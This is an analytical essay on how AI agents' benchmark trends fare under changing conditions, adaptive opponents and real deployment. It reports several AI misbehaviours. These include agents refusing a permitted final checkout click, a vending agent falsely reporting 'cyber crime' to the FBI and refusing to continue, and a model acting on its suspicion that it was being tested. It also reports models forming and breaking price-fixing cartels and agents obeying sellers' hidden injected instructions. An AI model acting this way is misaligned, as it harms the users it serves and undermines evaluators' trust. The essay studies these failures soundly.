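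In the ClawBench benchmark, agents attempt 153 everyday tasks on 144 real platforms, and software intercepts the final click so that no order goes through. *Agentic AI Evaluation That Matches Real Work* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%, while models of this class can complete 65% to 75% of tasks in simulated environments. Claude Opus 4.7 later reached the mid-40s on a refreshed set of tasks. Many of the failures had little to do with change. Sites blocked visitors that behaved like machines, and some agents reached the checkout but wouldn't make the final click.

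Scoring methods can also produce a false drop in performance. In *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), people judged agents on 300 tasks across 136 live sites. Success rates were far lower than those reported on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, and many recent agents did no better than a simple one from early 2024. But WebVoyager also uses live sites, so a changing web can't explain the difference. More likely causes are WebVoyager's easier tasks and, separately, inconsistent scoring, which *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) also describes. In one comparison that WebForge cites, an AI judge agreed with people about an agent's success only 68% of the time.

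Financial markets change every second. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) feeds models real-time data and has them manage a portfolio, with each decision building on the last. It found that models that did well on conventional tests did not necessarily trade well. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested four trading-agent designs with various models in live stock and cryptocurrency markets. The agent's design, including its risk tolerance, affected the results more than the choice of model did.

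Luck dominates trading results over short periods, so even a real difference in skill would be hard to see, and these results are weak evidence that general ability doesn't carry over to markets. Suppose one model earns an average of 1 percentage point a month more than another, and the monthly difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. After $n$ months, the standard error of the average is $5/\sqrt{n}$ points. It would take 100 months for the advantage to be twice the standard error, and both models would be obsolete by then. Trading tests can therefore reveal blunders, but they are almost no use for estimating a growth rate.

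### A year of running a vending machine

The longest series of results comes from *Vending-Bench*, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Backlund and Petersson (2025) made each step easy to test whether a model could stay on task for a long time.

In early 2025 most models couldn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, turning $500 into $2,218, but all of the models had runs that went badly wrong. One of Sonnet's lasted only about 18 simulated days:

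1. The model ordered stock, and the supplier's reply gave an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the model assumed that the goods had arrived and gave the order to restock the machine. They were due later in the day, so the restocking failed.
3. The model didn't check again. It decided that the system had broken down, looked for a support team that didn't exist and wrote to imaginary executives.
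4. It announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI.
5. It answered every further prompt to continue by insisting that the business was dead. It still had $476.

The surprise was small, and waiting a few hours would have solved it. The run failed because the model never tested an outdated belief and kept acting on it. Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. OpenAI's o3-mini stopped using the correct format for tool calls and spent about 1,300 messages unable to act. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It declared the business a failure, then much later noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

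Running out of memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models there was almost no correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped (0.17). A smaller model did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory.

Better models seem to have largely overcome this kind of collapse. The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds much more disruption. Suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted firms go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The best models still use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. Their results now depend more on how well they find suppliers and bargain. Earlier models struggled with dishonest suppliers. GPT-5.1, for example, paid scammers in advance and bought soda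 at inflated prices, according to *evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026).

The probability $f$ from the earlier illustration, that a late delivery is fatal, has fallen sharply in about a year and a half. This is the best sign so far that $f$ falls as models improve. But a missing delivery eventually becomes hard for the agent to overlook, because it has nothing to sell. In FutureSim, an outdated forecast causes no such problem until the question resolves, and models from 2026 were still slow to revise their forecasts.

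### Steady gains in dollars

Andon Labs has tested several generations of models on Vending-Bench 2. The table combines its leaderboard with results from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is the average final balance over five or six runs, and models in the same row may have come out at different times.

| Claude Opus | Balance | GPT | Balance | Grok | Balance |
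|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | $8,018 | 5.5 | $7,524 | 4.3 | $35 |
| 4.7 | $10,937 | 5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 4.5 | $3,887 |
| 5 | $11,182 | 6 Astra | $15,515 | 4.6 | $9,047 |
| 5.5 | $9,235 | 6 Sol | $14,428 | 4.7 | $10,537 |

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the record balance as of mid-November 2026 at $16,484, set by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That is about twice what Opus 4.6, released in February, earned. The best balance therefore took around nine months to double, while METR's horizon would grow more than fourfold in that time if it doubled every 131 days.

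The growth also has a different shape. Andon Labs finds that a straight line fits the successive record-holders well, with a gain of $822 a month (R² = 0.95), so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Going from $2,000 to $4,000 takes two and a half months, and from $8,000 to $16,000 almost ten.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's benchmark description, *Vending-Bench 2*. Starting from Gemini's record, models would reach that amount in nearly five years if the balance kept growing linearly, but in about a year and a half if it kept doubling every nine months.

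Slower growth in dollars may not mean slower growth in ability, though. One machine on one street has a limited number of customers, so even a manager whose skill doubled every four months couldn't keep doubling its profit. Early models could earn more by staying in business, while later ones have to find better prices. To convert dollars into a time horizon, researchers would need to know how well people do after different amounts of practice, and there is almost no evidence on this. In the original version, a single person played for five hours and finished with $844 after 67 simulated days. The $63,000 figure was calculated, and nobody has confirmed it by playing the game.

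The original scores can't extend the series backwards either. Those runs stopped after 2,000 messages, however many days had passed, and version 2 changed the scoring, gave agents better tools for notes and reminders, and made conditions harder. There is also no calm version of the game, with honest suppliers and punctual deliveries, to show how much the disruption lowers scores. Results also vary from run to run. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, while Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5's average alone. Repeating runs is expensive, at $810 each for GPT-6 Astra.

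Newer models have sometimes done clearly worse than older ones, which is rare on METR's suite. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both earned less than the older Opus 4.7, and that Andon Labs first suspected a fault in the benchmark. He links Opus 4.8's drop to Anthropic's account of having removed part of its training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, the lower score reflects a change in training and is poor evidence about whether general ability carries over to changing conditions. A company could likewise raise its score quickly by training for this kind of work.

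Fable 5.2 is the most striking case, because it topped the general index that O'Shei describes but came only twelfth here, with $9,628. It ordered in small quantities, missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. 新智元 reports that the model had also recognised the test. It recalled details of the original paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners weren't real. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and planned disruptions. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to these suspicions. But an agent that believes every surprise is staged will respond to what it thinks the test's designer intends, as well as to the surprise itself. More capable models may be more likely to notice that they are in a simulation.

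## How do agents fare when other actors adapt to them?

The dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 are simulated and try much the same tricks on every agent. A real swindler would drop the tricks that failed and repeat the ones that worked. When conditions change independently of what an agent does, its results depend on how well it handles those changes on average. An opponent who adapts looks for the change that the agent handles worst and keeps using it.

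In a hypothetical game with 100 possible openings, an agent wins 99% of games that start with any of 99 openings, but only 10% of games that start with the other one. It wins 98.1% of games against opponents who choose their openings at random, but only 10% against an opponent who has found the weak opening and always plays it. A newer model cuts the loss rate on the other 99 openings from 1% to 0.1%. This raises its win rate against random opponents to 99%, but it still loses 90% of games against the opponent who plays the weak opening.

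In the earlier hazard-rate illustration, the chance $f$ that a change is fatal would then depend on the agent's worst weakness, which barely affects an average score.

### Superhuman players with weak spots

In 2017 OpenAI presented a program that beat professionals one-on-one at Dota 2, a battle game in which players fight alongside computer-controlled soldiers. When more people played against it, some found ways to win. One was to lure its soldiers into a long chase around the map, which the program handled badly.

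A later system, OpenAI Five, played the full five-a-side game. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 and then played anyone who wanted to challenge it online for several days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so 13 of those losses were to teams that had already beaten it. The average win rate is a poor guide to how OpenAI Five would do against a team that has worked out how to beat it.

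Go provides the more extreme case. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. It won more than 97% of its games without playing Go well in any ordinary sense. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo responds to the danger too late. People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help.

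KataGo had become superhuman by playing an enormous number of games against itself, but that practice had not removed the flaw. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80% to 90% of their games against each defended system.

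These Go programs aren't language models, and the attackers had far more practice against a fixed version of the program than most real opponents get. Still, Go shows that a system's average skill can rise to a superhuman level while it continues to do very badly against a well-prepared opponent.

### Agents that rewrite competing programs

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from a contest between programs the models write. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) paired eight models against each other in six games, including poker, a tank battle and a survival game called BattleSnake. Each model maintains a program that plays for it over a tournament of 15 rounds. Between rounds, the model has up to 30 turns to read the records of past games and edit its code. It can't see its rival's code, and its only memory of earlier rounds is what it has written into its own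 files.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 70% of its tournaments, the highest share, though it came fourth at poker. It won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of rounds after a loss and below 15% after five straight losses. For OpenAI's o3, the chance of winning the next round fell from 65% to 26% after a single loss. Yang and colleagues interpret these drops as an inability to reconsider a failing strategy or adapt to an opponent.

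The drop is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Suppose a model's relative strength never changes during a tournament. It wins 95% of rounds in 70% of its matchups and only 15% in the other 30%, for an overall rate of 71%. Most of its losses come in the hard matchups, so it wins just 25% of the rounds that follow a loss, and 15% after five losses in a row. These invented numbers are close to Sonnet's real ones, even though no model in the example got worse. The model in the example still fails to turn a bad matchup around, but its rival was also revising its program throughout.

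Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the records of the models' editing sessions between rounds, and it agreed with human judges in about 90% of cases. For every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, more than 65% of rounds included edits with no basis in the game records or in any test. Models often read the first lines of one game's record and stated why they had lost before reaching the moment that decided the game. In BattleSnake, Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported reasons for a loss in 46% of rounds. Across all the games, it tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 tested its changes in only about a fifth.

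Models gained little from being able to read their opponents' code in one variation of Core War, a game in which small programs try to disable each other. Each model could see its rival's code from the previous round. Sonnet 4.5 looked almost every time and won slightly fewer rounds than it had without access. GPT-5 looked in only 13% of rounds, and its share of wins rose by about eight percentage points. A human programmer with the same access would expect to find a weakness and write a program to exploit it. The models mostly didn't manage that, which also means they weren't very dangerous opponents for one another.

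Human-written programs were much harder to beat. Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against an expert's entry. Yang and colleagues also ranked 58 human programs for one game and 264 for another, and had models work their way up from the weakest. No model beat every program in either game. How far they got is unclear because the paper treats a higher rank number as a better result, which would mean that GPT-5 mini beat 57 of the 58 programs. But the order of the models suggests that rank 1 is the strongest program, in which case the best models beat only about a quarter of the programs in each game.

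The human programs never change, so the ladders measure how good a model's program is, not how well the model copes with an opponent who adapts. The human comparison may also be out of date, since all eight models are from 2025. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes a contest in which programmers write code to do as well as possible on an open-ended problem. OpenAI's entry narrowly lost to one human in 2025 and won easily in 2026. But the problem doesn't adapt to the contestants, so the result shows that models have become much better programmers and leaves open whether they now study their opponents more carefully.

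### Markets and conversations

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses such as restaurants. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had some sellers use manipulative tactics, including fake credentials, invented customer reviews and hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them, but GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the dishonest sellers because of the hidden instructions.

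All the models, including the ones that resisted manipulation, tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering something better. The sellers in these experiments followed fixed tactics and didn't learn from their sales. In a real market, sellers would soon learn that answering quickly helps them more than improving their offers, and customers would get worse deals from the same agent. The measured losses therefore understate what this weakness could cost once sellers adapt.

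An agent can also change its own approach as a conversation goes on. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ALSO*, put language models into simulated social situations where each character has a personality and a private goal. Before each turn, separate software chooses one of several strategies for the agent, such as cooperating, bargaining firmly or withholding information. It picks strategy $k$ with a probability

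$$\pi_k \propto e^{\eta S_k}$$

where $S_k$ is a running score for the strategy and $\eta$ controls how strongly the software favours high scores. With two strategies and $\eta$ = 1, a lead of one point gives the better strategy a 73% chance of selection. The software keeps some randomness on purpose, because a partner can learn to exploit an agent that always does what has worked best so far. A small neural network predicts how well each strategy would do at the current point in the conversation, so the software doesn't have to try them all.

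Li and colleagues report that the method raised the overall score by 16.6% and the relationship score by 83.8%. It leaves the language model unchanged, so developers could add a similar method to an existing agent without retraining it. But the scores came from another language model, and there is no formal guarantee that the method will keep up with a changing partner. The partner also has only one conversation to respond, while a supplier who deals with the same agent for a year has much longer to learn its habits.

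### A shop with playful customers

Project Vend tested an agent on customers who had plenty of time to adapt to it. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that Claudius was told to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it could take notes, search the web and talk to customers on Slack.

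The customers were Anthropic employees, and they quickly learned that Claudius would give in if they asked nicely. According to Anthropic, they talked it into handing out discount codes and then into cutting other people's prices based on those codes. Some got items for free, including a tungsten cube. One customer's request for such a cube had made metal blocks popular, and Claudius sold them at a loss. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense in a shop where almost all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

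In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, it moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave it better records of its customers and of what it had paid for stock. Anthropic also required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the new procedures and tools. It is less impressed by the chief executive, which approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused.

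Employees still found new ways to cause trouble. Claudius was ready to agree to buy onions later at a fixed price until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. It offered a security job that paid less than the local minimum wage. An employee also rigged a vote on the chief executive's name and briefly convinced Claudius that a human had become its boss.

The *Wall Street Journal* ran its own version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, with worse results. Journalists persuaded the agent to give away almost everything, and it also ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Adding a chief executive helped until a journalist produced forged board documents that removed the chief executive's powers, and prices went back to zero.

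So the improvement in Anthropic's offices didn't protect a similar shop against people with new ideas. This fits Simione and Nolfi's distinction between progress against opponents a system has already met and progress against new ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so we can't tell how much the better models helped. Much of the adaptation on the agent's side seems to have come from its developers, who took months, while a customer needed only a few messages.

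### Networks with and without defenders

Computer security has both a well-measured trend and real opponents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents on simulated company networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports the institute's results on a 32-step exercise for models released over 18 months. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In April 2026 the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole exercise, which it did in three out of ten attempts.

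Those networks had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute therefore cautioned that its results don't show whether a model could succeed against a well-defended network. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting somebody who then shut the attack down, even an agent that never made a mistake would finish only 19% of the time. Better models might also be stealthier, which would lower that 5%, but tests on undefended networks can't measure how quickly it would fall.

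*Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025) studies contests where AI agents attack and defend at the same time. The attackers gained initial access in 28% of cases, and the defenders patched their systems in 54%. The defenders' success rate fell to 24% when they also had to keep their services running, and to 15% when they had to prevent every intrusion as well. Under these added requirements, neither side had a clear advantage. The defenders were the same kind of agent as the attackers, so the results don't show how agents would do against a professional security team. There was also no comparison with undefended versions of the same systems, so we can't tell how much the defenders reduced the attackers' success.

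The practice-network trend is good evidence that models are getting better at the technical part of an attack. These results don't establish how large the gap is for defended networks or whether it is growing.

### How much effort opponents will make

This evidence can make opponents look stronger than they usually are. Finding an agent's weaknesses takes time and money, and most people who deal with the agent have no reason to look for them. The attack on KataGo relied on a large amount of computing power and unlimited practice games. A supplier who gets one email a week from an AI purchasing agent learns far more slowly, and may lose the customer by trying something too obvious.

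The cost of finding a flaw matters less when many people use the same agent, though. If a flaw takes $50,000 to find and is worth $25 each time somebody exploits it, it isn't worth looking for in an agent that only one small shop uses. But the search breaks even after 2,000 exploits, which is very few for an agent with millions of users. People will also search for weaknesses for fun, as the *Journal*'s staff did, and one person's discovery quickly spreads to everybody else in the room.

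Agents can also practise against opponents. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write and revise game-playing programs. Whenever the best program clearly surpassed its current opponent, it became the next opponent. The resulting programs did well against 15 established methods and in games that were new to them. This is encouraging evidence of general skill, but the established methods weren't built to find flaws in the new programs. The Go program KataGo also did well against its earlier opponents, until researchers trained a program specifically to beat it.

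When both sides adapt quickly, they can also cause swings like those in the traffic app example. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *AI-Farol*, describe a bar that learns from its customers how to set prices, while the customers learn when the bar is too crowded. If both sides learn slowly, they tend to settle, but fast learners can keep reacting to each other indefinitely. An agent's results in such a market could look good or bad depending on the week they were measured.

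The best defense of the trend is that many jobs involve hardly any adversaries. Software bugs, for example, don't change in response to a programmer's methods. Colleagues do adapt to an agent, but mostly in helpful ways, by learning which jobs it does well, how to phrase a request and what to check afterwards. METR's tasks have no such colleagues, so the static trend could even understate how useful agents become in cooperative teams.

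That reply applies to a lot of programming and office work, where I expect adaptation by opponents to matter little. It applies to much less of sales, purchasing, fraud prevention and security. An agent doing harmless office work can also face adversaries if it reads email or web pages that outsiders wrote.

### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena comes closest to what a forecaster would most like to see, which is several generations of models facing opponents that adapt. Several of the simulated vending businesses share a location and compete for the same customers. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, they know their rivals are AI agents, but they see only human pseudonyms and don't know which model is behind each one. A game is long enough for the agents to learn a good deal about one another. It lasts about 2,000 turns, according to AI Engineer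 (2026), compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks listed there.

The model that earns the most alone often doesn't win when models compete. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won an April round against Opus 4.7, which earns about $3,400 more when each runs alone. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5, which also earns more alone. In September, the same model led in both settings. The table compares average balances when each model runs alone with balances in the July round and in the four September games that Andon Labs reports.

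| Arena round | Model | Balance alone | Balance in the arena | Arena as share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

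Balances are lower in the arena, as expected, because the machines share customers. Which setting shows faster progress between rounds depends on the model pair. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, the balance rose by 50% alone and by about 42% in the arena, which by itself would suggest that the arena lowers balances without much changing their growth. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, however, the balance fell by 17% alone and rose by about 16% in the arena.

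The rivals had changed as well. Kimi K3, the third competitor in July, finished with only about $3,200, and Grok 4.7 was much stronger in September. GPT-6 Sol may therefore have improved more than its arena balance suggests. Checking this would require running both generations against the same opponents. Four games are also too few to detect a modest difference in growth.

Cooperation between rivals distorts the balances further, because a change in a model's willingness to collude can look like a change in its skill. A cartel can raise every member's income without any of them getting better at dealing with competition, much as the price-copying shops in the earlier policy-regret example both earned more at the high price. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times and never took part.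 Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations at the company, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

Cartels didn't always hold, either. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in the July contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, and Opus 5 still came second.

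There is a little evidence that progress alone and progress against rivals go together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 was a step back in both settings. CodeClash also allows two comparisons between successive models. It uses Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, in which a lead of $d$ points gives an expected win rate of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

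Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about four months after Sonnet 4 and is rated 166 points higher, so it should win 72% of the tournaments between them. GPT-5 came out about four months after o3 but is rated only 17 points higher, which corresponds to a 52% win rate.

These ratings show that newer models can beat older ones even when the older ones get to respond. They don't give a doubling time, because they only compare models of about the same age with each other. A person or company trying to exploit an agent in 2028 will have better tools too, and neither CodeClash nor the arena shows which side will improve faster.

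## How far does real deployment fall short of static test suites?

Companies that use agents in their own work can measure success on whatever jobs come up, not only on tasks designed for a test. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind, for research work its staff delegate to coding agents. Conditions change during this work, as when colleagues edit the same code, training runs go wrong overnight, or a researcher revises the goal halfway through. Agents succeed at this work much less often than we would expect from their benchmark time horizons, but factors other than these changes could explain most of the shortfall.

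### Research work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures a task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would need, since nobody times people on the tasks the agents do. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which may overstate the agents' performance because they tend to do worse on such tasks.

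In November OpenAI published new figures with an updated method. They count only the tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This measure doesn't count a task as a success if the agent finished it with a little help. Help is common. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The agents are also much more useful than one might expect from a 46% success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount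 for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained about the agents' research judgment.

Success varies widely with the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. On METR's average curve, success falls from 79% to 25% when tasks become about 16 times as long.

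Agents do better at monitoring training runs than at the other task, even though monitoring is the more nonstationary job. A training run keeps changing whatever the agent does. The comparison isn't clean, because the monitoring tasks may be shorter, and noticing a problem is easier than fixing it. But if changing conditions caused most of OpenAI's failures, agents would probably score lower on monitoring than on the other task.

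### Minutes instead of hours

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist who had argued two months earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. For the benchmark figures, he takes each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, and converts it into a METR-style time horizon. All his comparisons are at 80% success.

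| Benchmark-based or forecast horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Index estimate for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* forecast scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index estimate for the best models, September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the two multiples gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

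Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

The 33-fold figure is the fairest of these comparisons because it compares the benchmark and internal estimates for matching models. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months of progress at the 131-day rate. The gap is consistent with METR's own estimate of a factor of 1.5 for each point of messiness, which would predict a 33-fold gap on work about nine points messier than the average task in its suite. METR puts writing a good research paper in that range.

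Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. This claim matters more to a forecaster, because it would mean the gap is in growth rate as well as level.

### Three objections

In an addendum, Naam answers critics' objections about the choice of index, the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead, and tasks that nobody could have completed.

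The index does mix different abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, largely because of mathematics. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall score therefore slightly overstates Astra's ability for a comparison with METR's software tasks. But the two-point difference between Astra's overall and software scores is only half the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is too little to produce five doublings.

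The gap also remains without the index. METR's November update reportedly found that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, dividing by the usual factor of five gives an 80% horizon of eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

The objection about Anthropic is harder to assess because the company hasn't published success rates by task length, an omission Naam criticises in the main essay. Anthropic has instead published the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led", which can't be converted into a time horizon. According to The Rundown AI's summary, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind the measure.

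METR, which was allowed to look more closely, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the result concerns benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well Claude does on ordinary work inside the company. A large lead for Anthropic could help explain the bigger multiples in the table, but not why OpenAI's agents fall so far short of the benchmark estimate for matching models.

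Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the comparison. METR intends all its tasks to be solvable, and people have completed many of them. But a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible and agents follow METR's average curve on the rest, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. The impossible tasks then shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of five, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

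Comparing horizons at 80% success is therefore a strict test, and some of the 33-fold gap may come from tasks that a person would also have failed. OpenAI could check this by having researchers attempt a random sample of those tasks.

Another reason not to take the factor of 33 too literally is that tasks in METR's suite hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, as Nguyen and Fithian found. Horizons of 9 and 12 minutes fall inside that range, where a small difference in skill makes a large difference to the horizon. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, going from 12 minutes to 30 takes little extra skill, and the part of the gap that reflects real difficulty is closer to 13-fold.

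### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on growth. The logit of a success rate $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and on METR's curve it falls by a fixed amount $s$ each time a task's length doubles. An 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon implies

$$s = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2 5} \approx 0.6$$

since the logit of 80% is $\ln 4$ and a factor of five is about 2.3 doublings. When success on tasks of a fixed length rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the horizon has doubled this many times:

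$$\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p_2) - \operatorname{logit}(p_1)}{s}$$

A rise from 23% to 46% implies that the time horizon doubled about 1.75 times in seven months, or once every four months. The four-to-eight-hour tasks imply 2.1 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. On METR's trend, the horizon would double about 1.6 times in seven months at the 131-day rate and 1.9 times at the November rate of 3.6 months. On this evidence, agents improved at OpenAI's own work about as fast as they did on the static suite.

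That seems to contradict Naam, but the two claims concern different parts of the curve. The check above borrows METR's slope. If we instead draw a logistic curve through OpenAI's own two points for each month, placing the groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the horizons come out as follows:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1.4 |
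| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

The October figure for 80% success is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's multiples imply. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. So Naam may be right that the gap at 80% is widening, even though performance on longer tasks roughly kept pace.

I wouldn't rely much on the second row, though. It uses two points to extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, more than double the March figure. The 50% horizon would have changed by only eight minutes.

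If the slow growth at 80% is real, a constant share of impossible tasks can't explain it, because that would shorten the 80% horizon by the same factor in March as in October, leaving the growth rate unchanged. The share of impossible or badly specified tasks would have to rise, which could happen if researchers give agents more ambitious tasks as the agents improve. People outside OpenAI have been doing this. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who asked for at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

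Changes in what people delegate can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose OpenAI's researchers delegated only monitoring, with a fixed 79% success rate, and serving code, with a fixed 25% rate. If monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them, average success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. In its September report, OpenAI named monitoring as one of the uses that had grown notably. The real mix contains many more kinds of work, so this shift can hardly account for the whole rise, but OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

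Errors in the estimated human times matter less here, unless the errors changed between March and October. ErnestScribbler found with METR's data that such errors affect horizons far more than doubling times.

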